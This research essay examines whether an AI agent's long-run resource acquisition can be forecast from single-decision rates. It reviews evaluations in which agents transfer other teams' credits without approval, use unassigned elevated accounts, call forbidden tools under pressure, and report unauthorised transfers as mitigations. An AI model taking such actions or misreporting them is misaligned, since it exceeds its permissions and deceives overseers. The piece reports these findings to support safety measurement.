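# Predicting how much an AI agent acquires over a long run from how often it acquires in single decisions

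## What is being predicted, and from what?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's control panel, with little human help. Companies use agents to write software, run experiments and manage servers. Much of this work gives the agent access to resources such as computing time, money, passwords and permissions. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an old argument in AI safety, resources help with almost any goal, so a capable goal-directed system will tend to gather them whatever its final goal is. Researchers have therefore begun to test how often models take more resources than their tasks require.

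In most of these tests, an evaluator gives the model one prepared choice, or a task that lasts some minutes, and records whether it takes something extra. A few hundred repetitions yield a rate, say 2%. But a deployed agent may make hundreds of linked choices over several days, and its owner wants to know how much it will have acquired by the end. It isn't obvious that the 2% rate is enough to predict that total.

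### How an agent's past enters its next choice

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message, which returns control to the user, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, leaving the earlier text unchanged, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Bolin notes that one user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the context window, which is the most text a model can process at once. When the prompt grows past a threshold, Codex compacts it by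 replacing the full history with a shorter list of items.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) puts the same loop in symbols. The context starts as $c_1 = (s, q)$, where $s$ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and $q$ the question or task. Each step $t$ then adds a thought $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and an observation $o_t$, so that

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, r_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The model draws its next thought from a probability distribution that depends on the context $c_t$, and its next action from one that depends on $c_t$ and that thought. So the agent's earlier actions are among the inputs to every later one. They also change the environment. If the agent gave itself a permission at step 40, it still has that permission at step 300, even if compaction has since removed the line that mentions it.

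Small early differences can matter a lot in such a loop. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software issues, repeating each task ten times under each set-up. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one episode of work. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero did not remove the variation.

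### A server agent short of quota

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its cloud servers for a month. The agent schedules training jobs and restarts machines that crash. The company's account has a cap on how many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) it may use at once. When a job doesn't fit under the cap, the agent can file a request and wait, borrow another team's unused allowance, or submit the job through a higher-cap account that nobody assigned to the agent.

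*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven terminal tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline, and the shortcut is to use someone else's account with elevated privileges. In another, a team is running out of cloud credits. The agent may scale down services and request an extension, but it also has a tool for transferring credits from another team, and such transfers require the finance department's approval. In one matched pair of runs, the official steps left both GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 made the transfer and recorded the problem as mitigated, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

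Both models had access to the transfer tool, so the difference between them is in propensity rather than capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. More exactly, propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. A model too weak to find the transfer tool would also record no transfers, but an evaluator could learn nothing about its propensity from that record.

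An acquisitive action takes resources, permissions, budget or access beyond what the assigned task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) first sets a baseline of the minimum resources and permissions for each task, then flags only what exceeds it. An agent may use administrator rights for a repair that needs them, but it is acquisitive if it is asked to create a read-only account for an auditor and also gives itself password-free control of the whole machine. The 500-credit transfer is harder to classify because the team needed the credits and the agent lacked only approval. Breaking a rule to get what the task needs differs from taking more than the task needs, even if one action often does both, so a rate for one shouldn't stand in for a rate for the other.

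A decision-point probe puts a model in one prepared situation and records one choice. Romero and colleagues provide a very pure example, with 8,376 forced-choice questions covering 28 propensities, including need for power, the tendency to seek personal impact or control. Each question offers one option that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the tendency being tested, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. The single-decision rate, $p$, is the share of probes in which the model takes the acquisitive action. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use longer tasks, of up to 160 messages, but each attempt still yields one yes-or-no result for whether the model took the shortcut, so a forecaster would use their results in much the same way.

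A probe corresponds to an opportunity within a run, meaning a point where an acquisitive action is both available and useful. Most steps aren't opportunities. For example, the server agent usually has nothing to take when it reads a log file, but it does when the scheduler rejects a job for lack of quota.

### Any, how many, how much

The question "how acquisitive will this run be?" covers three separate forecasts: whether the agent acquires anything at all, how many times it acquires, and what its holdings are. Holdings are the resources and access the agent has at a given moment, and the forecast is mainly concerned with those it has at the end of the run.

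The server agent shows how much these can differ. In two invented runs of 200 opportunities each, the agent acquires at opportunities 20, 90 and 160, and its jobs need none of what it takes. Loans of quota lapse after 60 opportunities.

| Opportunity | Run A | Excess GPUs, run A | Run B | Excess GPUs, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | borrows 10 | 10 | raises its own cap by 10 for good | 10 |
| 90 | borrows 10; the first loan has lapsed | 10 | takes the right to approve quota requests | 10 |
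| 160 | borrows 10; the second loan has lapsed | 10 | approves 400 more for itself | 410 |
| 200 (end) | | 10 | | 410 |

Both runs get a "yes" on whether the agent acquired anything, and both have an acquisition count of three. But run B ends with 41 times as many excess GPUs, plus an approval right that a GPU count doesn't include. Order also matters, because if the agent in run B had taken the approval right at opportunity 200 instead of 90, it would have had no opportunities left to use it.

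The simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) makes the same separation. Each agent has a stock of power that shrinks by a fixed amount, $\kappa$, every turn and also changes by whatever the agent's actions gained or lost. An agent can draw between 0.5 and 5 units from a shared battery, or 10 units from a forbidden grid. A separate formula counts the forbidden acts. That count never falls, while the stock falls whenever an agent gains less than $\kappa$ in a turn.

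The forecast someone needs depends on what worries them. If a single stolen credential would be a serious incident, they need the probability that the agent acquires anything at all. A team that must investigate every violation needs a forecast of the number of violations. The larger worry, that AI systems will escape human control, is mostly about the agent's holdings, because these affect what it could do next.

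### The appeal of the short test

The direct way to learn about month-long runs is to watch many of them, but evaluators rarely can, for reasons given in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the UK AI Security Institute. Long runs take so much time and computing that evaluators can repeat them only a few times. The transcripts can fill hundreds of pages, and experts have to connect events that are far apart in them. The final score doesn't show abandoned strategies or attempts to game the test. In the paper's example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a finished machine-learning manuscript from a research brief. It made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and the whole run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) adds that as tasks lengthen, reference solutions,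 which evaluators use to understand how agents succeed or fail, become slower and more expensive to collect and validate.

Short tests look much cheaper than long runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that reproducing their results, 1,680 attempts by ten models, costs around $300, or about 18 cents an attempt. Short tests are also easier to grade. Their scripts inspect the state of the machine afterwards to check, for example, whether the job went through an unauthorised account. Judging whether an agent acquired too much over a long run means repeatedly deciding what the task needed at that point, which is contestable even for short tasks. In *SysAdmin*, a language-model judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51.

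Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would measure an agent's acquisition rate in isolated decisions, forecast its total holdings from that rate, and compare the forecast with full-length runs. Azarm and colleagues came fairly close to the right setting by chaining ten tasks, each with up to 25 turns, into one conversation to imitate a long deployment. But they leave open how predictably the propensities they observed transfer to real long-horizon deployments, and they suggest that control gained over days or weeks could compound. For now, the evidence has to come from related behaviours.

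### What the shortcut assumes

Let $X_t$ be 1 if the agent acquires at opportunity $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $n$ be the number of opportunities, and let $g_t$ be whatever an acquisition at $t$ still contributes to holdings at the end. Leaving aside losses of what the agent held at the start,

$$H_{\text{end}} = H_{\text{start}} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\, g_t.$$

The formula above is true by definition. To apply it, the constant-rate forecast estimates $p$ from a short test and treats every opportunity as an independent draw with that same $p$. It also needs values for $n$ and $g_t$. The forecast therefore makes four assumptions, each of which can fail on its own.

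The same $p$ has to hold at every opportunity. There are reasons to doubt this even for a model whose character never changes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the chance that a system responds well in a given situation as

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the situation, $\sigma$ is a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ sets its steepness, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. With $\theta$ held fixed, $P$ still moves as the limits move. A server agent with a constant appetite for quota might wait when the queue is short and take when the deadline is an hour away. This is why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single summary rates, which depend on the mix of situations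 in the benchmark. The effect can be large: when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. A forecast for a month of server work would have to know how often the official route will be blocked.

Independence is a separate requirement: what the agent did at opportunity 20 doesn't help predict what it will do at opportunity 90. If two of 100 copies of the server agent take quota every time and the other 98 never do, 2% of the copies acquire at each opportunity, as a constant rate requires, but no copy's total is close to the average. The agent loop is another reason to suspect dependence, because a record of the first acquisition is usually still in the context when the next opportunity comes up. Research on ordinary errors hasn't settled how such dependence behaves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents,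 reports bursts of warning signs before failures and drifting goals, which suggest that errors are correlated and worse than independent ones would be. It also reports outcomes that split into two groups and fit no single smooth curve. The survey concerns reliability rather than acquisition.

The forecaster must also know the number of opportunities in advance, and that number depends partly on the agent's behavior. In *SysAdmin*, when Grok-4 Fast found a task difficult, it tried for four or five turns and moved on. Azarm and colleagues never saw it cheat on the automated tests that check each task, though other models did after long struggles. They attribute this to its giving up before it reached the state in which the others began to cheat. A more persistent model meets more opportunities in the same month of work. An agent that has already acquired something does too. In run B, once the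 agent had the approval right, every later quota request was a chance to approve its own.

Finally, the forecaster needs to know how each acquisition affects holdings. In run A, the first two acquisitions were worth nothing by the end. In run B, the approval right added no GPUs itself, but the agent could not have acquired the 400 GPUs at opportunity 160 without it. Short tests seldom record the information needed to estimate these effects. In the cloud-credit task of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the scorer marks a violation when an unauthorised transfer succeeds. A transfer of 500 credits and a transfer of 50,000 each count as one violation, so a forecaster who predicted the number of violations perfectly would still not know how much the agent had.

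## What rates have been measured, and what are they rates of?

Published rates that a forecaster might use as $p$ for the server agent range from 0% to more than 90%. Part of this spread comes from differences between the models. The evaluators also counted different actions and divided by different totals, so the forecaster first has to work out what each number is a rate of.

### Per choice, per task or per conversation

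Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through seven tasks in eight variants, three times each. The model took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Few models had a rate close to that. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of all cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, took no shortcuts in 168 attempts each. Three of the tasks produced 84.9% of the cases: the cloud-credit shortfall, a software deployment that runs into a maintenance window, and an analysis that has to finish before its machine goes offline.

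Only three of the seven shortcuts involve taking or moving resources. The counts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give for these tasks are very different from one another:

| Task | Shortcut | Cases in 240 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-credit shortfall | transfer another team's credits without approval | 37 (15.4%) |
| GPU job with a deadline | submit through an elevated account that nobody assigned | 4 (1.7%) |
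| Ledger audit | move tokens into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes | 1 (0.4%) |

Together they give 42 cases in 720 attempts, or 5.8%. This is close to the overall 5.1% only by coincidence, because the average combines very different rates. Gemini 3 Flash transferred the other team's credits in 17 of 24 attempts but never used the elevated account in 24 attempts at the GPU task. All four cases in the GPU task came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. That task closely resembles the server agent's situation, and a forecaster who used the credit results to predict which model would misuse the elevated account would have picked the wrong one.

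These are also rates per attempt, and an attempt contains many choices. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 cases with the help of language models and found evidence of a deliberate shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. So most of the models that took a shortcut had chosen something else at least once before, and the rate per choice must be lower than 5.1%. The forced-choice questions of Romero and colleagues give a rate per choice only because each question contains a single choice.

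Azarm and colleagues calculate their rate per task, with ten tasks in each conversation. They tested seven models in four conditions, with ten conversations per model in each condition, for a total of 280 conversations and 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 40 cases, or 1.4% of tasks. The share of conversations with at least one confirmed case could be anywhere from 1.4%, if all 40 cases occurred in just four conversations, to 14.3%, if each occurred in a different one. The share of conversations matters more to anyone who plans to leave an agent running for a month.

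The unit of measurement can be unclear even within a single paper. Azarm and colleagues use "run" for both a ten-task conversation and a single task. Their margin-of-error formula uses the 40 conversations per model as its sample size, although each model's rate comes from 400 tasks. In their positive control, they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire additional privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The language-model judge flagged all 40 of the resulting runs, yet the control's average power-seeking score is only 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because the score averages over every task in a conversation, while one flagged task is enough to flag the whole conversation. The control confirms that the judge recognises blatant power-seeking, but it doesn't measure how often the judge misses subtler cases, such as an agent keeping a permission it no longer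 needs.

### Settings built to contain the temptation

A test for acquisition has to contain something worth taking, so each of these rates is conditional on a temptation that the researchers supplied, and it depends heavily on how much they supplied. In the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the official route raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points, the largest effect of any variant. Vague policy wording raised it by 4.8 points, and telling the model that success was critical left it unchanged. In two further variants, the policy permitted the shortcut, and the published differences imply that models took it in 17 of 210 attempts when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't.

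*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts the models under much more pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. One tool is safe. The system prompt names the other, forbids it and describes the harm it would do. Every call to the safe tool returns a server error, so the model can finish the task only by breaking the rule. The model then receives twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior senders, all on a single theme such as deadlines, money or the model's own replacement. It has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each message, for a maximum of 156, and the simulation ends as soon as it calls the forbidden tool.

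The score in this benchmark is the share of scenarios in which the model calls the forbidden tool at any point. The average over twelve models was 18.6% with no pressure and 46.9% when the simulation continued through all twelve messages. It reached 64.2% when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place. When the researchers asked, the models answered in more than 99% of scenarios that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool.

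Pressure also changed the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 3.6% without pressure to 12.2% with it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 3.7% to 77.8%. A forecaster who had only the rates measured without pressure would have treated the two models as interchangeable.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the increase to pressure, and they have some evidence. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. However, each message also gives the model another round of chances, and the score counts a forbidden call at any point, so a model with the same small chance of giving in during every round would also score higher after thirteen rounds than after one. Repeating the test with twelve neutral follow-up messages would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is an upper estimate of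 the effect of pressure on a single choice.

Pressure had much less effect in the other two experiments, the variant with critical stakes and the termination threat tested by Azarm and colleagues. In half of their conversations, they told the model that they would terminate it if its final pass rate was below 70%. With the threat alone, the judge flagged 1.00% of tasks (7), against 2.00% (14) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The legitimate route was usually open in both experiments. Perhaps urgency matters mainly once that route has failed. This would fit all three sets of results, but nobody has varied the two factors together.

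In *PropensityBench*, "power-seeking" and "resource deprivation" are names of pressure themes, so a high score under either heading doesn't mean that the model sought power or resources. The nearest outcome to acquisition is in a group of 199 scenarios about self-proliferation. Sehwag and colleagues found that, under pressure, OpenAI's o3 made forbidden calls in 8.8% of these scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 90.5%. Only 35 of the 199 concern acquiring and managing resources, and the rest cover behaviours such as self-copying and dominating other agents, so these figures aren't rates of resource acquisition.

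Researchers often have to adjust a test environment before the behavior they want to measure appears. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 environments, mostly ordinary office jobs such as sorting messages for an executive or reviewing security alerts, and looked for "unsanctioned" actions, those that violate norms or human intentions. Their first versions typically produced none, so they altered the environments until some appeared. They believe that others who study misalignment commonly do the same. A rate measured this way partly reflects how long the researchers kept adjusting the environment.

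For these reasons, it is risky to compare rates even when they agree. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded shortcuts in 17.6% of attempts when the official route was blocked, and the average in *PropensityBench* was 18.6% when the safe tool was broken but there was no pressure. The two studies used different models and counted different acts, and both averages include some models that scored near zero and others that scored far above 18%. The similar figures therefore don't show that models break the rules about 18% of the time when nothing else works.

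A forecaster would also need to know how often such situations occur in ordinary work, which none of these studies measures. If the server agent has a quota request blocked once a month, even a high rate of acquisition in that situation adds little to its expected total.

### One label for several behaviours

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as five behaviours, including resource acquisition. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest corrected rate of power-seeking, 5.56%, while the other six models range from 0% to 1.54%. But the researchers concluded that some of what the judge had flagged in Gemini models was hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes started another without instructions, guessing the objective from the name. In one conversation it invented a data-processing project and installed two software packages for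 it. The judge had to assign each incident to one category, and it labelled this one "environment modification" rather than "resource acquisition".

The agent's motive matters when someone uses the rate to forecast holdings in another setting, even though the agent ended up with software it didn't need either way. Hiding the task names might stop Gemini's confused overreach, but it wouldn't stop an agent that hoards quota because quota is useful.

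Claude Opus 4.6 received the same label for different behaviour. Under the termination threat, it went back to fix tasks it had failed earlier and openly stated that it wanted to get above 70%. The judge scored this as self-preservation. Opus never escalated its privileges, so most of its power-seeking rate has little to do with acquisition. The labels can also miss acquisitions, because the researchers tuned the judge not to flag unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. That is reasonable in an audit for alarming behaviour, but it excludes some permissions that should count in a forecast of holdings.

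Azarm and colleagues publish a separate resource-acquisition score for each model, ranging from 0 for Grok-4 Fast to 0.037 for GPT-5 mini, with an average of about 0.009. Each score is an average of marks that can take values such as 0.5 or 0.8, so it isn't necessarily the $p$ that a forecaster wants. GPT-5 mini's 0.037 could stand for about 15 flagrant cases in 400 tasks or 30 milder ones. The same model's score for power-seeking overall is only 0.008. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate of one of its parts, so the two scores can't both be rates of flagged tasks.

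The correction for the judge's mistakes has its own weakness. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the judge flagged, $q_0$ the share of harmless tasks that it rightly passed, and $q_1$ the share of genuine cases that it caught. The corrected rate is

$$r = \frac{f + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

There were 51 flags in 2,800 tasks, so $f = 0.0182$. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the flags, which gives $q_0 = 0.996$. The researchers set $q_1$ to 1 because the reviewers had found no missed cases. The formula then gives 1.43%, which equals the 40 confirmed cases divided by the 2,800 tasks.

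So the result depends on whether $q_1$ is 1. The reviewers began with 51 unflagged tasks and found no power-seeking in them. At 95% confidence, up to 5.7% of unflagged tasks could still contain it. That would be about 157 of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, nearly four times the number of confirmed cases. The reviewers then read more unflagged tasks and agreed with the judge every time, which lowers this upper bound, but the correction treats all 2,749 as if someone had checked them. It also applies the same $q_0$ to every model, so a model loses about 0.4 percentage points whether its flags were all correct or all mistaken.

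Automatic scripts avoid the judge's biases, but they make errors too. The audit by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found three cases in which the transcript showed no real shortcut. Two of these are the only cases recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its entire rate of 1.2% appears to be a scoring error. The model had used the official tools and declined to tamper with the shutdown controls, but a detector had apparently reacted to a word in a command that only read files. The differences between variants also imply that 18 of the 86 cases in the overall count occurred where the policy permitted the shortcut. Those 18 are evidence about whether models use what is useful, but they aren't violations, and whether they are acquisitive depends on what the task needed.

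Järviniemi and colleagues had a user ask an assistant to send an email opposing a time-sensitive GPU purchase, and they counted failure to send it as unsanctioned. The most recent Claude models in the study almost never failed when their goals matched the user's, but failed far more often when the goals conflicted. The researchers found in the transcripts that the models had often asked the user for clarification first. A forecaster who saw "GPU" and "unsanctioned" in a table of results might well mistake this rate of unsent emails for a rate of resource acquisition.

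### Which numbers carry over to another setting

Järviniemi and colleagues respond to these difficulties by studying how behaviour changes when one feature of the setting changes, and they give the absolute rates less weight. They chose 12 features, set each at random and independently of the others, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a formula for the chance of an unsanctioned action:

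$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1 + \dots + c_{12})}}.$$

Each $c$ is the effect of one feature. When the researchers pool several models and environments, they use the same effects for all of them but give each pair of model and environment its own starting level $b$. A forecaster may therefore be able to reuse the $c$ values in a new setting but must measure $b$ again.

The effects multiply odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to about 50%. In the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the official route multiplied the odds of a shortcut by about 11. If that effect held for a server agent with a rate of 0.5% on ordinary days, the rate would be about 5% when the official route was blocked. If blocking the route instead added 15.7 percentage points, the rate would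 be about 16%.

Six of the 12 features are strategic: they bear on whether misbehaving would serve the model's goals. They include a stated goal, a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, and a threat to replace the AI. The other six include instructions to act independently, irrelevant filler text and the date. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups by measuring how much each improves the formula's predictions. For example, if the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, then the strategic features contribute 60 when added first and 50 when added last. Their average contribution is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55%. In the real data, the strategic share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. This is a share of the variation that the 12 features explain, not of all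 the variation in what models do.

Some of the effects look consistent. When stating a goal or introducing a goal conflict had a large effect, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Filler text was much less consistent, making Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, which seems to contradict the drop from 17 cases to 1 that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found in their terminal tasks when they made the shortcut useless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that their cues were rather subtle and that they don't know whether the models picked them up, whereas in the terminal tasks the model could find out what the shortcut did. The terminal result seems the better guide for an agent with real tools, although it comes from a variant in which the shortcut was permitted.

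| Study | What $p$ means there | What a forecaster could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | chance of a shortcut in one attempt at a short task | the direction of the effects of need and usefulness |
| Azarm and colleagues | chance that one of ten chained tasks contains any of five kinds of excess | a rough expectation that flagrant cases are rare in routine administration |
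| Sehwag and colleagues | chance of at least one forbidden call while the safe tool keeps failing | a warning that calm tests may rank models wrongly |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | chance of a specified unsanctioned act in an environment tuned to produce some | the direction of the effects of goals and goal conflicts |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, first without and then with a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7 shortcuts in 9 attempts to none, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 4. Nine attempts are very few, but if the difference is real, a single sentence in the prompt can lower $p$ much more in one model than in another.

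The closest published evidence for the server agent is the GPU task, which each model attempted 24 times, only three of them with the official route blocked. Nine of the ten models never took the shortcut. Even if all 24 attempts were alike, a model that never took it could still have a true rate as high as 12%. The server agent may meet 200 opportunities in a month, so its owner would forecast no acquisitions by entering 0% and about 24 by entering 12%.

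## What would a constant rate predict over a long run?

The owner who entered 12% and forecast 24 acquisitions multiplied the rate by 200 opportunities. The constant-rate forecast also gives the chance that the agent acquires anything at all and how much the totals should vary from run to run. Some of these results depend much more than others on the decisions being independent of one another.

### From one choice to a whole run

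At one opportunity, the agent declines with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so it declines at all $n$ opportunities, and the run is clean, with probability $(1-p)^n$. Every other run contains at least one acquisition:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The number of acquisitions is $K = X_1 + \dots + X_n$, where $X_t$ is again 1 for an acquisition and 0 otherwise. Each $X_t$ has mean $p$. Its variance is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$, because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. Means always add, and variances add when the draws are independent, so

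$$E[K] = np, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(K) = np(1-p).$$

In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Opportunities | Chance of any, $p$ = 1% | Count, $p$ = 1% | Chance of any, $p$ = 5% | Count, $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 40.1% | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 64.2% | 1 ± 1.0 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 ± 1.0 | 99.4% | 5 ± 2.2 |
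| 200 | 86.6% | 2 ± 1.4 | 99.996% | 10 ± 3.1 |

At a rate of 1% over 100 opportunities, the expected count is one acquisition, but only about 37% of runs contain exactly one. About 37% contain none and 26% contain more than one.

To find where the chance of a clean run falls to one half, set $(1-p)^n = 0.5$ and solve for $n$:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At a constant rate, the chance that the agent has acquired something at least once reaches 50% after about 69 opportunities if the rate is 1%, and after about 13.5 if it is 5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the number of steps a model can complete without an error, but also has to assume that the model never corrects a mistake. A forecast of whether the agent acquires anything doesn't need that assumption, because an agent that returns borrowed quota has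 still taken it. A forecast of how much the agent holds has to account for returns.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a rule for when the rate is constant: doubling the length of a run squares the chance of success. If half of runs are clean after 69 opportunities, a quarter are clean after 138. The hazard, the chance of a first acquisition at this opportunity given none so far, stays at $p$ throughout. An agent with a known rate of 1% still has a 1% chance of acquiring at the next opportunity after 150 clean ones. In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly, so a long clean record gives the owner some reason to lower the estimate.

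### Why small errors in the rate grow

Suppose one model has a true rate of 0.5% per choice and another has a rate of 1%. In 200 single-choice trials, the second model would make one more acquisition than the first, on average. Over a run of 100 opportunities, the chance of at least one acquisition is 39% for the first model and 63% for the second.

The slope of the forecast with respect to $p$ is $n(1-p)^{n-1}$. At $p$ = 1% and 69 opportunities it is about 35, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in $p$ moves the forecast by about 3.5 points. At 5% and 200 opportunities the slope is below 0.01, because an acquisition is already almost certain. The expected count never levels off in this way, because an error in $p$ always produces an error $n$ times as large in the count.

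Sinha and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. But it also means that the owner of the server agent needs a very low rate of acquisition. For a 95% chance of no acquisitions in a month with 200 opportunities, the rate must be about 0.026%, or one acquisition in 3,900 opportunities.

### Counting opportunities instead of steps

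The $n$ in these formulas is easy to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. The agent took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside itself. A forecaster who used 98 for $n$ would have counted dozens of turns of waiting as chances to acquire something.

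Suppose the server agent handles 200 tasks and one in 20 offers a shortcut, so it meets about 10 opportunities. At the pooled rate of 5.1% per attempt from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' terminal tasks, the expected number of acquisitions is 0.51 and the chance of at least one is 41%. Setting $n$ to the 200 tasks instead of the 10 opportunities would raise the expected number to 10.2 and the chance to more than 99.99%.

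The rate $p$ and the count $n$ must use the same unit. If each attempt at the terminal tasks contained five choices, each with about a 1.0% chance of acquisition, the rate per attempt would be 5.1%. A forecaster who counted individual choices but used the rate per attempt would overestimate the total about fivefold.

The number of opportunities also varies from month to month. If half of all months had 20 opportunities and the other half had none, the expected count would still be 0.51, but the chance of any acquisition would fall from 41% to 32%. The chance would fall because some of the extra opportunities in a busy month would occur in runs that would have contained an acquisition anyway.

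An agent's competence affects $n$ too. The benchmark *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) calculates unsafe rates only over runs that reached a point where unsafe behaviour was possible, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of those runs. But across the models, roughly 35% to 49% of tasks failed before that point, because of problems such as trouble with logins or web pages. If Claude's early failure rate was in that range, it behaved unsafely in about 25% to 32% of all tasks. A more competent model with the same 49% rate would get past more login pages and so behave unsafely more often. But incompetence can also lengthen a run. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and some of the retries may be new opportunities.

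Opportunities also differ in how tempting they are. When the rates are known and the draws are still independent, the forecaster can replace the single $p$ with a separate $p_t$ for each opportunity:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t).$$

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured acquisition rates of 1.9% with the official route open and 17.6% with it blocked. At these rates, an agent with ten opportunities, two of them with the route blocked, would make 0.50 acquisitions on average and have a 42% chance of making at least one. Using the average rate for all ten gives nearly the same chance, 40%, but the two blocked opportunities account for 70% of the expected acquisitions.

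### What a clean test leaves open

Entering $p = 0$ for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, each with a clean record over 168 attempts, predicts a clean run of any length, which is more than any finite test can support. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with the same problem in small clinical trials that record no adverse events. A true rate $p$ produces $m$ clean trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

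$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

With 168 independent probes, the limit is about 1.8%. At that rate, a run with 200 opportunities would contain 3.5 acquisitions on average and would have a 97% chance of containing at least one. Substituting the limit into the forecast gives a formula for any length:

$$P_{\text{upper}}(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.05^{n/m}.$$

If a run has as many opportunities as the test had probes, a test with no acquisitions is still consistent with up to a 95% chance of at least one acquisition during the run. For a run with 10 opportunities, the limit after 168 probes is 16%. These are upper limits rather than best guesses, and a true rate of zero would fit the test result better.

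Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. The odds of the higher rate against the lower one change by a factor of

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^m.$$

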